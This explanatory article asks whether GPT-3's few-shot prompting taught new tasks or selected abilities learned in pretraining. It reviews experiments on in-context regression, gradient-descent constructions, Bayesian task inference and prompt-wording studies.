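# Did GPT-3's few-shot learning reveal an old ability or add a new one?

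## What few-shot prompting is, and the two questions in dispute

Few-shot prompting gets a language model to perform a task by including a few worked examples in its input, without changing the model itself. The technique became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model about ten times as large as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that, after a few examples, GPT-3 could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers, sometimes about as well as systems trained for the purpose. Many readers took this for a new ability that had come with size. Others hold that smaller models already had it in weak form, and that the examples mostly show which familiar task to perform.

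### From next-word prediction to a prompt

A model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Lapata's University of Edinburgh lecture *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning* gives the example "ICML 2021 is hosted" (ICML is a machine-learning conference), for which the most likely next tokens are "online" (probability 0.20), "virtually" (0.12) and "by" (0.08). Repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the model again produces sentences and whole articles.

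The model calculates the probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of them are weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. Pretraining sets their values. Developers run the model on an enormous body of text, and when it predicts the wrong token, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right one more likely. The result is a base model. Using the model after training, with its weights fixed, is called inference.

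Before GPT-3, the usual way to get a base model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of that job. It typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and the training changed the weights. Few-shot prompting puts the examples in the prompt instead, the text that the model has to continue. Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference with translation into French. In the zero-shot form, the prompt holds only an instruction and the word to translate:

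```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

The one-shot form adds one demonstration, that is, an input together with its answer:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
cheese =>
```

The few-shot form adds several:

```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
plush giraffe => girafe peluche
cheese =>
```

In all three cases the model continues the text, ideally with *fromage*. If a developer had fine-tuned the model on the same word pairs, the pairs for sea otter, peppermint and giraffe would have changed the weights one after another, and the resulting model would have translated "cheese" with no examples in the prompt. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps nothing from the examples once the prompt is deleted.

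Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for any improvement that comes from the content of the prompt rather than a change in the model's weights. The name is unfortunate because it leaves open whether the model learns anything in the ordinary sense. A more neutral measure is the few-shot advantage, which is a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same task. For example, GPT-3 was tested on a standard English-to-French translation task using BLEU, a scale that measures overlap with human translations. It scored 25.2 with no demonstrations, 28.3 with one and 32.6 with 64, so its few-shot advantage was 7.4 points.

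### The GPT-3 study

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that Brown and colleagues trained, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight shared one basic architecture and a context window (the longest text a model can take in at once) of 2,048 tokens, and each trained on 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text stayed fixed while size varied, the series is a fairly clean test of the effect of size, although larger models also use more computation on every token. The sizes are unevenly spaced, with each step up to 13 billion at most about threefold and the last step, to 175 billion, more than thirteenfold. If a score jumps across that last step, the series cannot show whether it would rise suddenly or gradually at the sizes in between.

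The authors tested all eight models in all three settings, on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks they made up to probe rapid adaptation, such as unscrambling words. For a few-shot test, they drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set and placed them in the prompt before the test question. They used as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. More demonstrations usually helped but not always, so where a separate development set existed, they tried several numbers on it and used the best one for the final test. On multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. On open questions, they scored the text the model generated.

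Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggested that larger models are perhaps better at learning from context, but warned readers not to treat the average as a rigorous benchmark. The few-shot advantage also varied widely by task. Demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, but only from 88.3% to 88.6% on the Winograd schemas, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Smaller models benefited too. On the trivia set TriviaQA, 64 demonstrations raised even the 125-million-parameter model's accuracy from 4.2% to 7.0%.

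For some tasks, including translation, the zero-shot and few-shot prompts had different formats, which complicates these comparisons. Part of the 7.4-point advantage in French, for example, may come from the wording around the demonstrations rather than from the demonstrations themselves.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes the whole process as "meta-learning", with an outer loop and an inner loop. In the outer loop, pretraining gives the model a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs within a single prompt, the model uses those skills to adapt to a task or to recognise it. The paper uses "in-context learning" only for this inner loop. Although the title calls the models "learners", a footnote says these terms are meant to "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch at inference time or recognises patterns from its training.

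In its section on limitations, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, the training text already contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a task it knows in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. The paper is neutral about few-shot prompting in general, but it says GPT-3's place on the spectrum may vary with the task and gives opinions on particular tasks. Translation must come from pretraining, whereas unscrambling words and using invented ones seem especially likely to be new skills. On word scrambling, the paper says the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though it concedes that it cannot be certain such puzzles were missing from the training text.

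### Teaching or selecting, new or old

Two separate questions run through the argument about GPT-3, and people often answer both at once without noticing.

The question about the prompt is whether demonstrations teach or select. *Is attention required for ICL?*, *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023)

 puts it as a choice: either models genuinely learn from their prompts, or the prompts only bring relevant parts of the training data to the surface. The French example leans towards selecting. Three word pairs about otters, peppermint and giraffes carry no information about the French for cheese, so a model that answers *fromage* must have had the word already, and the demonstrations can only have made clear what kind of answer the prompt calls for. A rule invented for the occasion is different. If the demonstrations pair inputs with answers in a way that no training text ever did, a model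 that gets the next case right must have taken the rule from the prompt.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gave the two processes the names that most later work uses. Task recognition means working out from the prompt which known task it calls for. Task learning means picking up a mapping from inputs to answers that the model did not already have. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two processes to different attention heads, the components that control which parts of the text a model draws on at each step.

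The question about the model is whether large models gained an ability that small ones lacked. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests they did, describing in-context learning as highly correlated with model size and mostly observed in larger models such as GPT-3. The alternative is that small models have the same ability in a weaker form.

Two pairs of answers are common enough to name. The acquisition view is that learning from demonstrations is itself a new ability that large models gained. The elicitation view is that few-shot prompting mainly draws out abilities that pretraining had already given models, including smaller ones. (Elicitation is the general word for getting a trained model to show an ability it already has.) The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, and all four combinations are coherent.

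| | Large models gained an ability | Small models already had it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations teach | Only large models can pick up a new task from a prompt (the acquisition view) | Models of any size can pick up a new task from a prompt, some better than others |
| Demonstrations select | Large models can do tasks that small ones cannot, and demonstrations point to them | Small models know the tasks too, if less well, and demonstrations point to them (the elicitation view) |

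Pan and colleagues found support for both views. In classification experiments with the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families, they separated the effects of task recognition and task learning. Recognition alone gave respectable scores that did not improve with larger models or more demonstrations, which is broadly consistent with the elicitation view. Task learning emerged as models grew and kept improving with more demonstrations, as the acquisition view predicts.

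Arithmetic illustrates how demonstrations might only select an ability the model already has, while greater size adds new ones. In the GPT-3 study, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time, even with demonstrations. The 175-billion-parameter model did significantly better without demonstrations than every smaller model did with them, so its advantage did not come from the prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes few-shot learning in general to the rich and varied knowledge that a large model contains.

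*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example of the remaining combination, teaching without size. It studies kernel regression, a classical statistical method that predicts by comparing a new input with stored ones. Each prompt is a short list of numerical inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the training prompts draw on a fixed set of rules, sixteen in one experiment. With little training data, the method learns only the average rule. With more, it approximates a general solution that also works for rules outside the training set. With more still, it memorises the sixteen rules and treats every prompt as an instance of one of them. The method thus moves from something like teaching to something like selecting as its training data grows. Linear rules are very different from language, so the result is only weak evidence about what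 small language models could do in 2020. It does show that learning a new task from a prompt does not, in principle, require a huge network.

### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI usually start from past progress, so a trend break, a jump well above what the earlier rate predicted, makes them inaccurate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures such a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score had been rising by two points a year and then gained twenty at once, the jump would equal ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts considers large jumps very rare across technologies and finds no convincing argument that AI should be an exception, though it treats the question as open.

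A new ability that appears as models grow may be a break in the trend, but it could also be predictable from the trend. GPT-3's error at predicting text, for instance, fell along almost the same curve as smaller models' error. If people draw out an old ability by asking differently, scores may jump just as sharply, but the models had the ability before anyone measured it, and the earlier part of the trend line was too low.

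The two cases also call for different precautions. If models gain new abilities as they get larger, tests on today's models may give little warning of what larger ones can do. If better prompts draw out abilities the models already had, a poor score may reflect the prompt more than the model. Existing models may then have a capability overhang, a gap between what they do with present methods and what they could do with better ones.

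## The case that models learn new tasks from the prompt

The acquisition view starts from Brown and colleagues' description of GPT-3's pretraining as an outer loop and its adaptation to the prompt as an inner one. Text often contains small tasks that repeat, such as a column of sums or a list of words with their translations, and a model predicts the later items better if it can infer the pattern from the earlier ones. Pretraining should therefore favour weights that let the model pick up patterns quickly. The inner loop takes place within a forward pass, the single series of calculations that turns an input into a prediction. If this account is right, GPT-3 contains a learning algorithm that nobody programmed, and the demonstrations in a prompt are its training data.

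### Invented words and scrambled letters

Brown and colleagues looked for signs of this inner learning in tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, the prompt defined a made-up word and GPT-3 had to use it in a sentence, after one to five examples with other made-up words. When the prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote about one that an uncle had given as a gift. When it defined "to screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 inflected the verb, writing "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". The meanings can only have come from the prompt. Still, dictionaries often follow definitions with example sentences, so the task itself may have been familiar, and five unscored completions are weak evidence.

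Word puzzles gave firmer results. The authors distorted 10,000 common English words in various ways and asked GPT-3 to recover the originals.

| Puzzle | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

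The first two rows show why the authors thought GPT-3 was learning at test time. But GPT-3 may have scored low without demonstrations because it failed to understand the instruction, even if it could already strip symbols out of a word. The last row is hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt. A person would see the rule after an example or two, but a hundred examples did not teach it to GPT-3. This may be partly because GPT-3 receives text as tokens, which cover about 0.7 of a word on average, rather than letter by letter.

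*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports evidence that GPT-3 had not simply memorised its arithmetic answers. A search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit addition problems and two of the 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating rather than in remembering. But GPT-3 may have learned the procedure during pretraining. The training text was so large that nobody could be certain which tasks the model had met before, so other researchers turned to models whose training data they had made themselves.

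### Fitting a function the model never saw

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. It used linear functions, which multiply each number in the input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. For example, with coefficients w = (2, −1), the input x = (3, 2) gives w·x = 2×3 − 1×2 = 4. In the main experiment, w and x each contained 20 numbers.

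For each training prompt, the researchers drew a new random w and a series of random inputs, then calculated the answer to each input. The prompt listed each input followed by its answer: x₁, w·x₁, x₂, w·x₂ and so on. The model had to predict each answer from the pairs before it, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared error. Over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, the model was trained on 32 million different functions and no text. Like GPT-3, it was a transformer, but with 9.5 million parameters it was less than a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-3 model. For the test, the researchers fixed the weights and gave the model prompts made from new functions.

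The benchmark was least squares, the classical method of finding the coefficients that best fit a set of examples. Each pair gives one equation in 20 unknowns, so 20 pairs determine w exactly and the error of least squares falls to zero. On a scale where always answering "zero" scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 pairs, too few to determine w fully, the transformer also did about as well as least squares.

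Memorisation cannot explain this. If the model had simply picked the best match among the 32 million functions from its training, its error would have been around 0.2, hundreds of times larger than it actually was. The researchers also trained a model on only 10,000 functions. Picking the best match would then have given an error of about 0.5, yet the model did almost as well as before. In this setting, the model took the coefficients from the prompt rather than using the demonstrations to find a stored answer.

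The model learned an approximation to least squares that worked best near its training conditions. It was accurate when the demonstrations all came from one region of the input space and the question from another, with an error of 0.004 after 40 pairs. When the researchers tripled the size of the inputs, which does not affect least squares, the error rose to 0.58.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on harder families of functions. On decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a transformer had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, against 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. Part of this lead came from pretraining on similar trees. Every question in those trees asked whether a particular input number was positive, and when the researchers gave XGBoost only the signs of the numbers, its error halved to 0.31.

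### A learning algorithm in the forward pass

If a model with fixed weights can fit a new function, it must do the fitting within its calculations. It may do this by gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can carry out one step of gradient descent internally.

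Suppose that the guess for w starts at zero and that the prompt contains N pairs of inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ. After one step of gradient descent, the prediction for a new input is:

```
prediction = (η / N) × [ y₁(x₁·x_new) + y₂(x₂·x_new) + … + y_N(x_N·x_new) ]
```

Here η is the step size. The formula adds up the answers in the prompt, weighting each by how closely its input aligns with the new one. An attention layer does much the same when it compares the current position with earlier ones and adds up information from them accordingly. For example, with the demonstrations (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 and the new input (3, 2), the bracket equals 2×3 − 1×2 = 4. With η = 2, the prediction is also 4, which is correct. One step gives the exact answer because the two demonstration inputs are at right angles and have length one. Other inputs generally need more steps, and each further layer can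 supply one.

This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer on random linear functions and found that its weights matched their construction except in scale. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps. These results are for a simplified attention layer without the softmax, which turns the comparisons into proportions. The match was worse when the softmax was included.

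Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a more standard transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent too, as well as ridge regression, a variant of least squares that favours small coefficients. Trained models with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. So even the smallest models learned something from the prompt, and larger ones learned it better.

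Akyürek and colleagues also looked for traces of the calculation by training small networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from a model's internal activity. The probes could recover the sum of each input multiplied by its answer, an intermediate step in least squares, around layer 7, and the coefficients around layer 12. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the model did not encode the quantities in the simple form that their proofs use.

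*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out that, from the outside, such a model behaves like any standard learning algorithm, since it takes in a set of examples and returns predictions. The algorithm is unusual because it was produced by training on prompts.

### How varied the training must be

Garg and colleagues drew a new function for almost every prompt, whereas real training data contains a limited range of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested how much this matters. They trained transformers on a fixed pool of linear functions, each with eight coefficients, and varied the size of the pool. Then they compared the models with two ideal methods. The first is a precise version of selecting. It assumes that only the functions in the pool exist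 and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations better. The second, ridge regression, is a precise version of learning and allows any coefficients.

With up to about 64 functions in the pool, the transformer behaved like the first method, doing very well on the functions from its training and poorly on new ones. With larger pools it moved gradually towards ridge regression, and at 32,768 functions it handled new functions about as well as ridge regression did. Raventós and colleagues also increased the amount of training without adding functions. In pools of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 functions, more training made the model rely more on its pool. The effect reversed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, above which more training made the model better at new functions. More data is therefore not enough by itself to make a model learn new tasks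 from a prompt, and more data of the same kinds can make it worse at doing so.

Every training prompt comes from the pool, so a model minimises training error by assuming that every prompt does. A model that handles new functions well has therefore not minimised its training error, which *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* calls "rather paradoxical". The paper's proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the general solution is roughly the simple part of the memorising one. The general solution depends only on the average of the functions in the pool and how they spread around it, while memorising depends on finer statistical details, so a model generalises because it has not yet learned those details.

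If so, the number of tasks matters less than how they are distributed. In one test, the authors trained a simple network on only four functions with three coefficients each, chosen to spread evenly in all directions. The network generalised, and had not memorised the functions after a billion samples. Transformers did similarly with 256 functions. When the authors adjusted the pool to remove one of the finer details, the model kept generalising throughout training, but with an ordinary random pool it began to memorise.

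Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced learning and recognition to different circuits within one small network. Their prompts were long sequences drawn from an alphabet of ten symbols, and a hidden table set the probability that each symbol would follow another. The learning circuit, a form of induction head, estimates the table from the prompt by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checking what followed them. The recognition circuit condenses the sequence into a code for one of the tables seen in training, and later layers use the code to retrieve that table. When the researchers inserted the code from one sequence while the model was processing another, the model made predictions from the first sequence's table.

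Which circuit the network used depended on the number of tables and the length of training. With fewer than about 94 tables, it memorised them from the start. Between that number and an estimated 7,000, it first learned to estimate new tables, then switched to memorising if training went on long enough. With more than that, it did not switch, apparently because there were too many tables to store and retrieve. Where recognition works, it needs a shorter prompt than estimation does to predict well.

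### From number sequences to language

The researchers trained all these models on the same skill they later tested. Each training prompt was a set of examples that followed one hidden rule, and the model could succeed only by working out the rule. Ordinary text rarely has this structure. The experiments show that a transformer can learn from its prompt and that training on prediction can produce this ability, but not that pretraining on text produces it.

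*Context Collapse* (2026) goes too far when it says that work on gradient descent in the forward pass established in-context learning as a general-purpose capability of transformers. The existence of weights that would let a transformer learn this way is little evidence that GPT-3 has such weights. Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues were more careful in the original papers. The former left open how far large language models learn this way, and the latter offered the idea only as a hypothesis.

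Whether these models learn a new task also depends on what counts as a task. A transformer trained on linear functions already encodes, in effect, the expectation that the next function will be linear, and the prompt supplies only the coefficients. Someone who regards "linear regression" as the task could say that the model recognised it. It still counts as task learning because the coefficients were new to the model, but the task belongs to a familiar family. None of these experiments shows a model learning a wholly unfamiliar kind of task.

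*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) trained models with only a million parameters on the output of automatically generated programs, which is closer to the mixed patterns of text than lists of demonstrations are. The models learned several tasks from the prompt, including reversing a string and finding the largest number in a list. Models of the same size trained on other artificial data could not learn all of these tasks. This suggests that the ability can arise as a by-product of prediction, but only from suitable data.

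It is hard to judge whether text is varied enough, because nobody knows how to divide it into tasks and count them. Raventós and colleagues suggest that it may well be, since the diversity threshold in their experiments was moderate. But diversity cannot easily explain why larger GPT-3 models gained more from demonstrations, because all eight models trained on the same amount of text. In the smaller regression models, greater capacity raised the threshold, so a larger model needed a more varied pool of tasks.

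The experiments are also hard to reconcile with a strict minimum size for in-context learning, because a transformer with 9.5 million parameters can learn a new function from its prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* puts the original boundary at around 100 billion parameters and adds that it keeps shrinking. That boundary may describe when the ability became useful in language models.

Tests of language models themselves provide more direct evidence. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby demonstration led to one answer and following the rule in the prompt led to another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer, and most of the rest preferred the rule-based answer. Many language models can therefore combine information from across a prompt, as the acquisition view requires, but not every model does.

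*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models with publicly available weights often had difficulty using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal activity encoded them. The best commercial reasoning models it tested were also unreliable. *CL-bench* (2026) tested models on 1,899 realistic tasks that require new knowledge from the prompt. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Newer models may do much better. But GPT-5.1 was far more capable than GPT-3, so GPT-3's size alone evidently did not give it a strong general ability to learn from prompts.

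## The case that examples only point to a task the model already knows

Adding 64 translated sentences to the prompt raised GPT-3's translation score, even though they contain far too little French to learn the language from. On the elicitation view, GPT-3 learned to translate during pretraining, and the examples only indicate that translation is the task.

This view requires that the model can do the task before it processes the prompt, and that its failures without demonstrations come from misinterpreting the request. Any equally clear request should then work as well as a set of demonstrations. The view does not depend on whether smaller models had the same skills.

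### What fifty sums could teach

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made this argument in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), almost as soon as the GPT-3 study appeared. The post discussed Brown and colleagues' arithmetic tests, which put 50 solved problems in the prompt. If GPT-3 works out its answers rather than remembering them, it may have learned ordinary arithmetic from its training text. It would then learn nothing about the plus sign from the 50 problems, because its skill already depends on the sign having its usual meaning. Alternatively, GPT-3 may be a general reasoner that can handle any system of symbols, including fake arithmetics with their own rules. The problems would then matter a great deal, because they would show which system was in force. But nostalgebraist thought such an ability would be remarkable in a language model, and doubted that Brown and colleagues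 believed GPT-3 had it.

That leaves the possibility that GPT-3 uses the problems only to recognize that the task is ordinary arithmetic, but fifty seems far too many for that. As nostalgebraist pointed out, after 49 correct sums, a fiftieth could only rule out something perverse, such as a system just like addition except that "52" means 37.

The scores only partly fit this argument. In the GPT-3 study, one solved example raised accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, leaving almost no room for more examples to help. On three-digit addition, one example raised accuracy from 34.2% to 65.5%, and 50 raised it to 80.4%. If the examples only showed the model that the task was addition, it is not obvious why 50 would help more than one.

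A later essay by the same author, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), suggests one answer. GPT-3 learned to imitate many writers, including careless and ignorant ones, so to predict text well it has to estimate which mistakes the current writer is likely to make. Fifty correct sums are better evidence of a careful writer than one correct sum. This explanation would fit the elicitation view, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the three-digit scores.

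Another possibility is that GPT-3 had only partly learned arithmetic. A Stanford AI Lab post describes a study by Razeghi and colleagues of another language model, GPT-J. The model's accuracy on numerical problems was closely related to how often the numbers appeared in its training text, regardless of how many demonstrations it was given. This supports the claim that the skill comes from pretraining. But it also suggests that the skill was incomplete, because someone who had mastered addition would not do better with familiar numbers. Demonstrations might help a model with an incomplete skill in ways that they could not help a competent one.

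In a later review of the 2020 post, nostalgebraist stood by most of it, including the complaint that the term "meta-learning" had caused confusion. Nostalgebraist withdrew a remark that the GPT-3 paper was nearly the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, and admitted having been too confident that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, while still believing it. The 2021 essay also names arithmetic as the only ability nostalgebraist knew of that seemed to switch on suddenly with size, and a later note adds two more cases from early results of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Arithmetic is therefore poor evidence that small models already had the skill, though it is still a good example for questioning what demonstrations do.

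### Translation without demonstrations

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested whether a clear request could replace the demonstrations. They had two versions of GPT-3, called Babbage and Curie, translate French into English. Their simplest prompt named the two languages and gave no instruction:

```
French: [sentence to translate]
English:
```

They compared it with their reproduction of OpenAI's format and with a longer prompt that described a masterful translator about to translate the phrase flawlessly. The table gives the BLEU scores.

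| Prompt | Demonstrations | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's format, reproduced | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Two-line prompt | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Two-line prompt | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Two-line prompt | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On Curie, the bare prompt scored 33.3 with no demonstrations, compared with 27.9 for ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format. Adding ten demonstrations to the bare prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points. On Babbage, the bare prompt did slightly worse than ten demonstrations in OpenAI's format, but the masterful translator prompt did better than both.

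Adding a single demonstration to the bare prompt lowered the score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell read the output and found that GPT-3 had treated the example as relevant to the meaning of the next sentence, as if both belonged to one story. Several unrelated examples make it clearer that each one stands alone.

nostalgebraist's 2021 essay describes how the blogger janus followed up these results. When GPT-3 failed without demonstrations, it often produced a blank line or more French instead of a translation. An overall score hides this, because a model that translates two of every three sentences well and skips the third can score the same as one that translates all three badly. janus suspected that when GPT-3 did translate, it did so about as well without demonstrations as with them, and a further experiment seemed to confirm this. If so, the demonstrations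 mostly indicated that the task was translation.

Reynolds and McDonell acknowledge that they lacked the time and money to test more than one task, although they say that simple format changes also improved many of GPT-3's worst zero-shot results on other tasks, particularly question answering. Their scores were also well below the published ones. Curie scored 27.9 with ten demonstrations, whereas OpenAI had reported 31.4 for its 13-billion-parameter model with one demonstration and 38.3 with 64. Reynolds and McDonell suggest that OpenAI may have changed its service or used settings they didn't know about, and the service's limits kept them from trying 64 demonstrations. The bare prompt therefore beat the demonstrations they could test, but not OpenAI's best published result.

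They also had to infer the models' sizes, and probably got them wrong. They assumed that Curie had 13 billion parameters and Babbage 6.7 billion. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, ran both on standard tests and found that Curie's scores matched those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model and Babbage's matched those of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?* quotes a list from the company that gives nearly the same sizes. This does not affect the comparison between prompts, since each model was compared with itself. It also does not explain the shortfall on Curie, because OpenAI's published one-demonstration score for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 31.6, was about the same as for the larger one.

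The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 could translate French without being shown how, and that OpenAI's zero-shot score understated this ability. It is weaker evidence that demonstrations add nothing once the request is clear, because that claim rests on a difference of 0.1 points in one language pair. Reynolds and McDonell themselves recommend demonstrations for tasks that are hard to describe or need an unusual format.

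### Choosing a task by Bayes' rule

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that the parts of a document are related. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model predicts the text better if it infers that the document is a biography. Given a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the model can use the same kind of inference to continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

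Bayes' rule describes how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. In simplified form, Xie and colleagues' account is:

```
p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of  p(answer | input, task) × p(task | prompt)
```

Pretraining fixes the first factor, the probability of the answer for a given task. Each demonstration changes the second factor, the probability of that task given everything in the prompt.

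Suppose that before any demonstrations the model gives "translation" a probability of 1%, and that each demonstration is 20 times as likely if the task is translation as if it is anything else. The odds on translation start at 1 to 99. One demonstration raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%. A second raises them to 400 to 99 (80%), and a third to 8,000 to 99 (99%). Suppose also that the model gives the right answer 90% of the time if the task is translation, and never otherwise.

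| Demonstrations | Probability of "translation" | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% |

The score rises from 1% to 90% although the model's French never improves. A weaker translator, right 40% of the time, would follow a curve of the same shape up to 40%. The wording of a prompt can have the same effect as demonstrations. If the labels "French:" and "English:" were 8,000 times as likely to appear in translation as in any other task, they would have the same effect as three demonstrations, and adding real ones would make almost no difference. The bare prompt on Curie produced roughly this result.

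Real prompts are less tidy, because they join examples that would rarely follow one another in ordinary text. A biography of Einstein does not normally go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still identify the right task if each demonstration provides more information about the task than the unnatural transitions obscure. After n demonstrations, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one is multiplied by roughly exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of each demonstration's probability under the wrong task divided by its probability under the right one. In the example above, r is ln(1/20), or about −3, so the wrong tasks soon become negligible. If r is close to zero, the model needs many more demonstrations.

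The inputs, the format, the range of answers and the pairing of inputs with answers all help the model identify the task. Longer demonstrations should therefore help, and even demonstrations with random answers may help somewhat.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that the prompt's task is one of the tasks underlying that text. The second assumption rules out new tasks, so the theory shows how a model could select a task it already knows, but not that models do nothing else. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár's objection that the assumptions about how the prompt relates to the training data are very strong. It adds that a model can make the best possible predictions without working internally like a Bayesian predictor.

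### A language with five hidden concepts

Xie and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial language called GINC. Its documents are strings of meaningless tokens, and one of five hidden concepts governs each document. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which reuses the language, describes how to generate it. Each concept is a table of random probabilities for moving from one hidden state to another. The program uses the table to pick the next state, writes down the token that goes with it and repeats. A model receives only the tokens, so it has to infer the concept from their order.

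The training data had 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Each test prompt contained up to 64 short sequences from one concept, and the model had to predict the last token of another sequence from the same concept. Transformers improved with more and longer demonstrations, as the theory predicts. So did LSTMs, an older type of neural network, which suggests that the structure of the training data matters more than any special feature of transformers.

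To check this, Xie and colleagues changed the data. Demonstrations no longer helped when a transformer trained on only one concept, or when the training text moved between tokens at random, even though that text contained every possible pair. When the prompts came from concepts outside the original five, the model failed to learn them from the demonstrations.

That last result may arise mainly because GINC has only five concepts, so it may be weaker support for selecting than it seems. Raventós and colleagues' transformers also relied on stored tasks until they had trained on enough different ones. Ordinary text surely contains far more than five kinds of task, so GINC shows that a model can select a known task without learning a new one, but not that GPT-3 does.

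*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also examined where a model might store its choice of task. It found that a model trained on GINC could condense the task in a prompt into a single vector, a list of numbers in its internal activity. But the researchers had added a training objective that rewarded this, and GPT-3 had no such training.

GINC also reproduced some of GPT-3's odder behaviour. In one variant with 12 concepts, the model did worse with a few demonstrations than with none but recovered with more, much as Curie did with the bare prompt. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unfamiliar structure interferes with the model's predictions at first. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The simplest version of the theory has trouble explaining this, because multiplying the odds by 20 three times gives the same result in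 any order.

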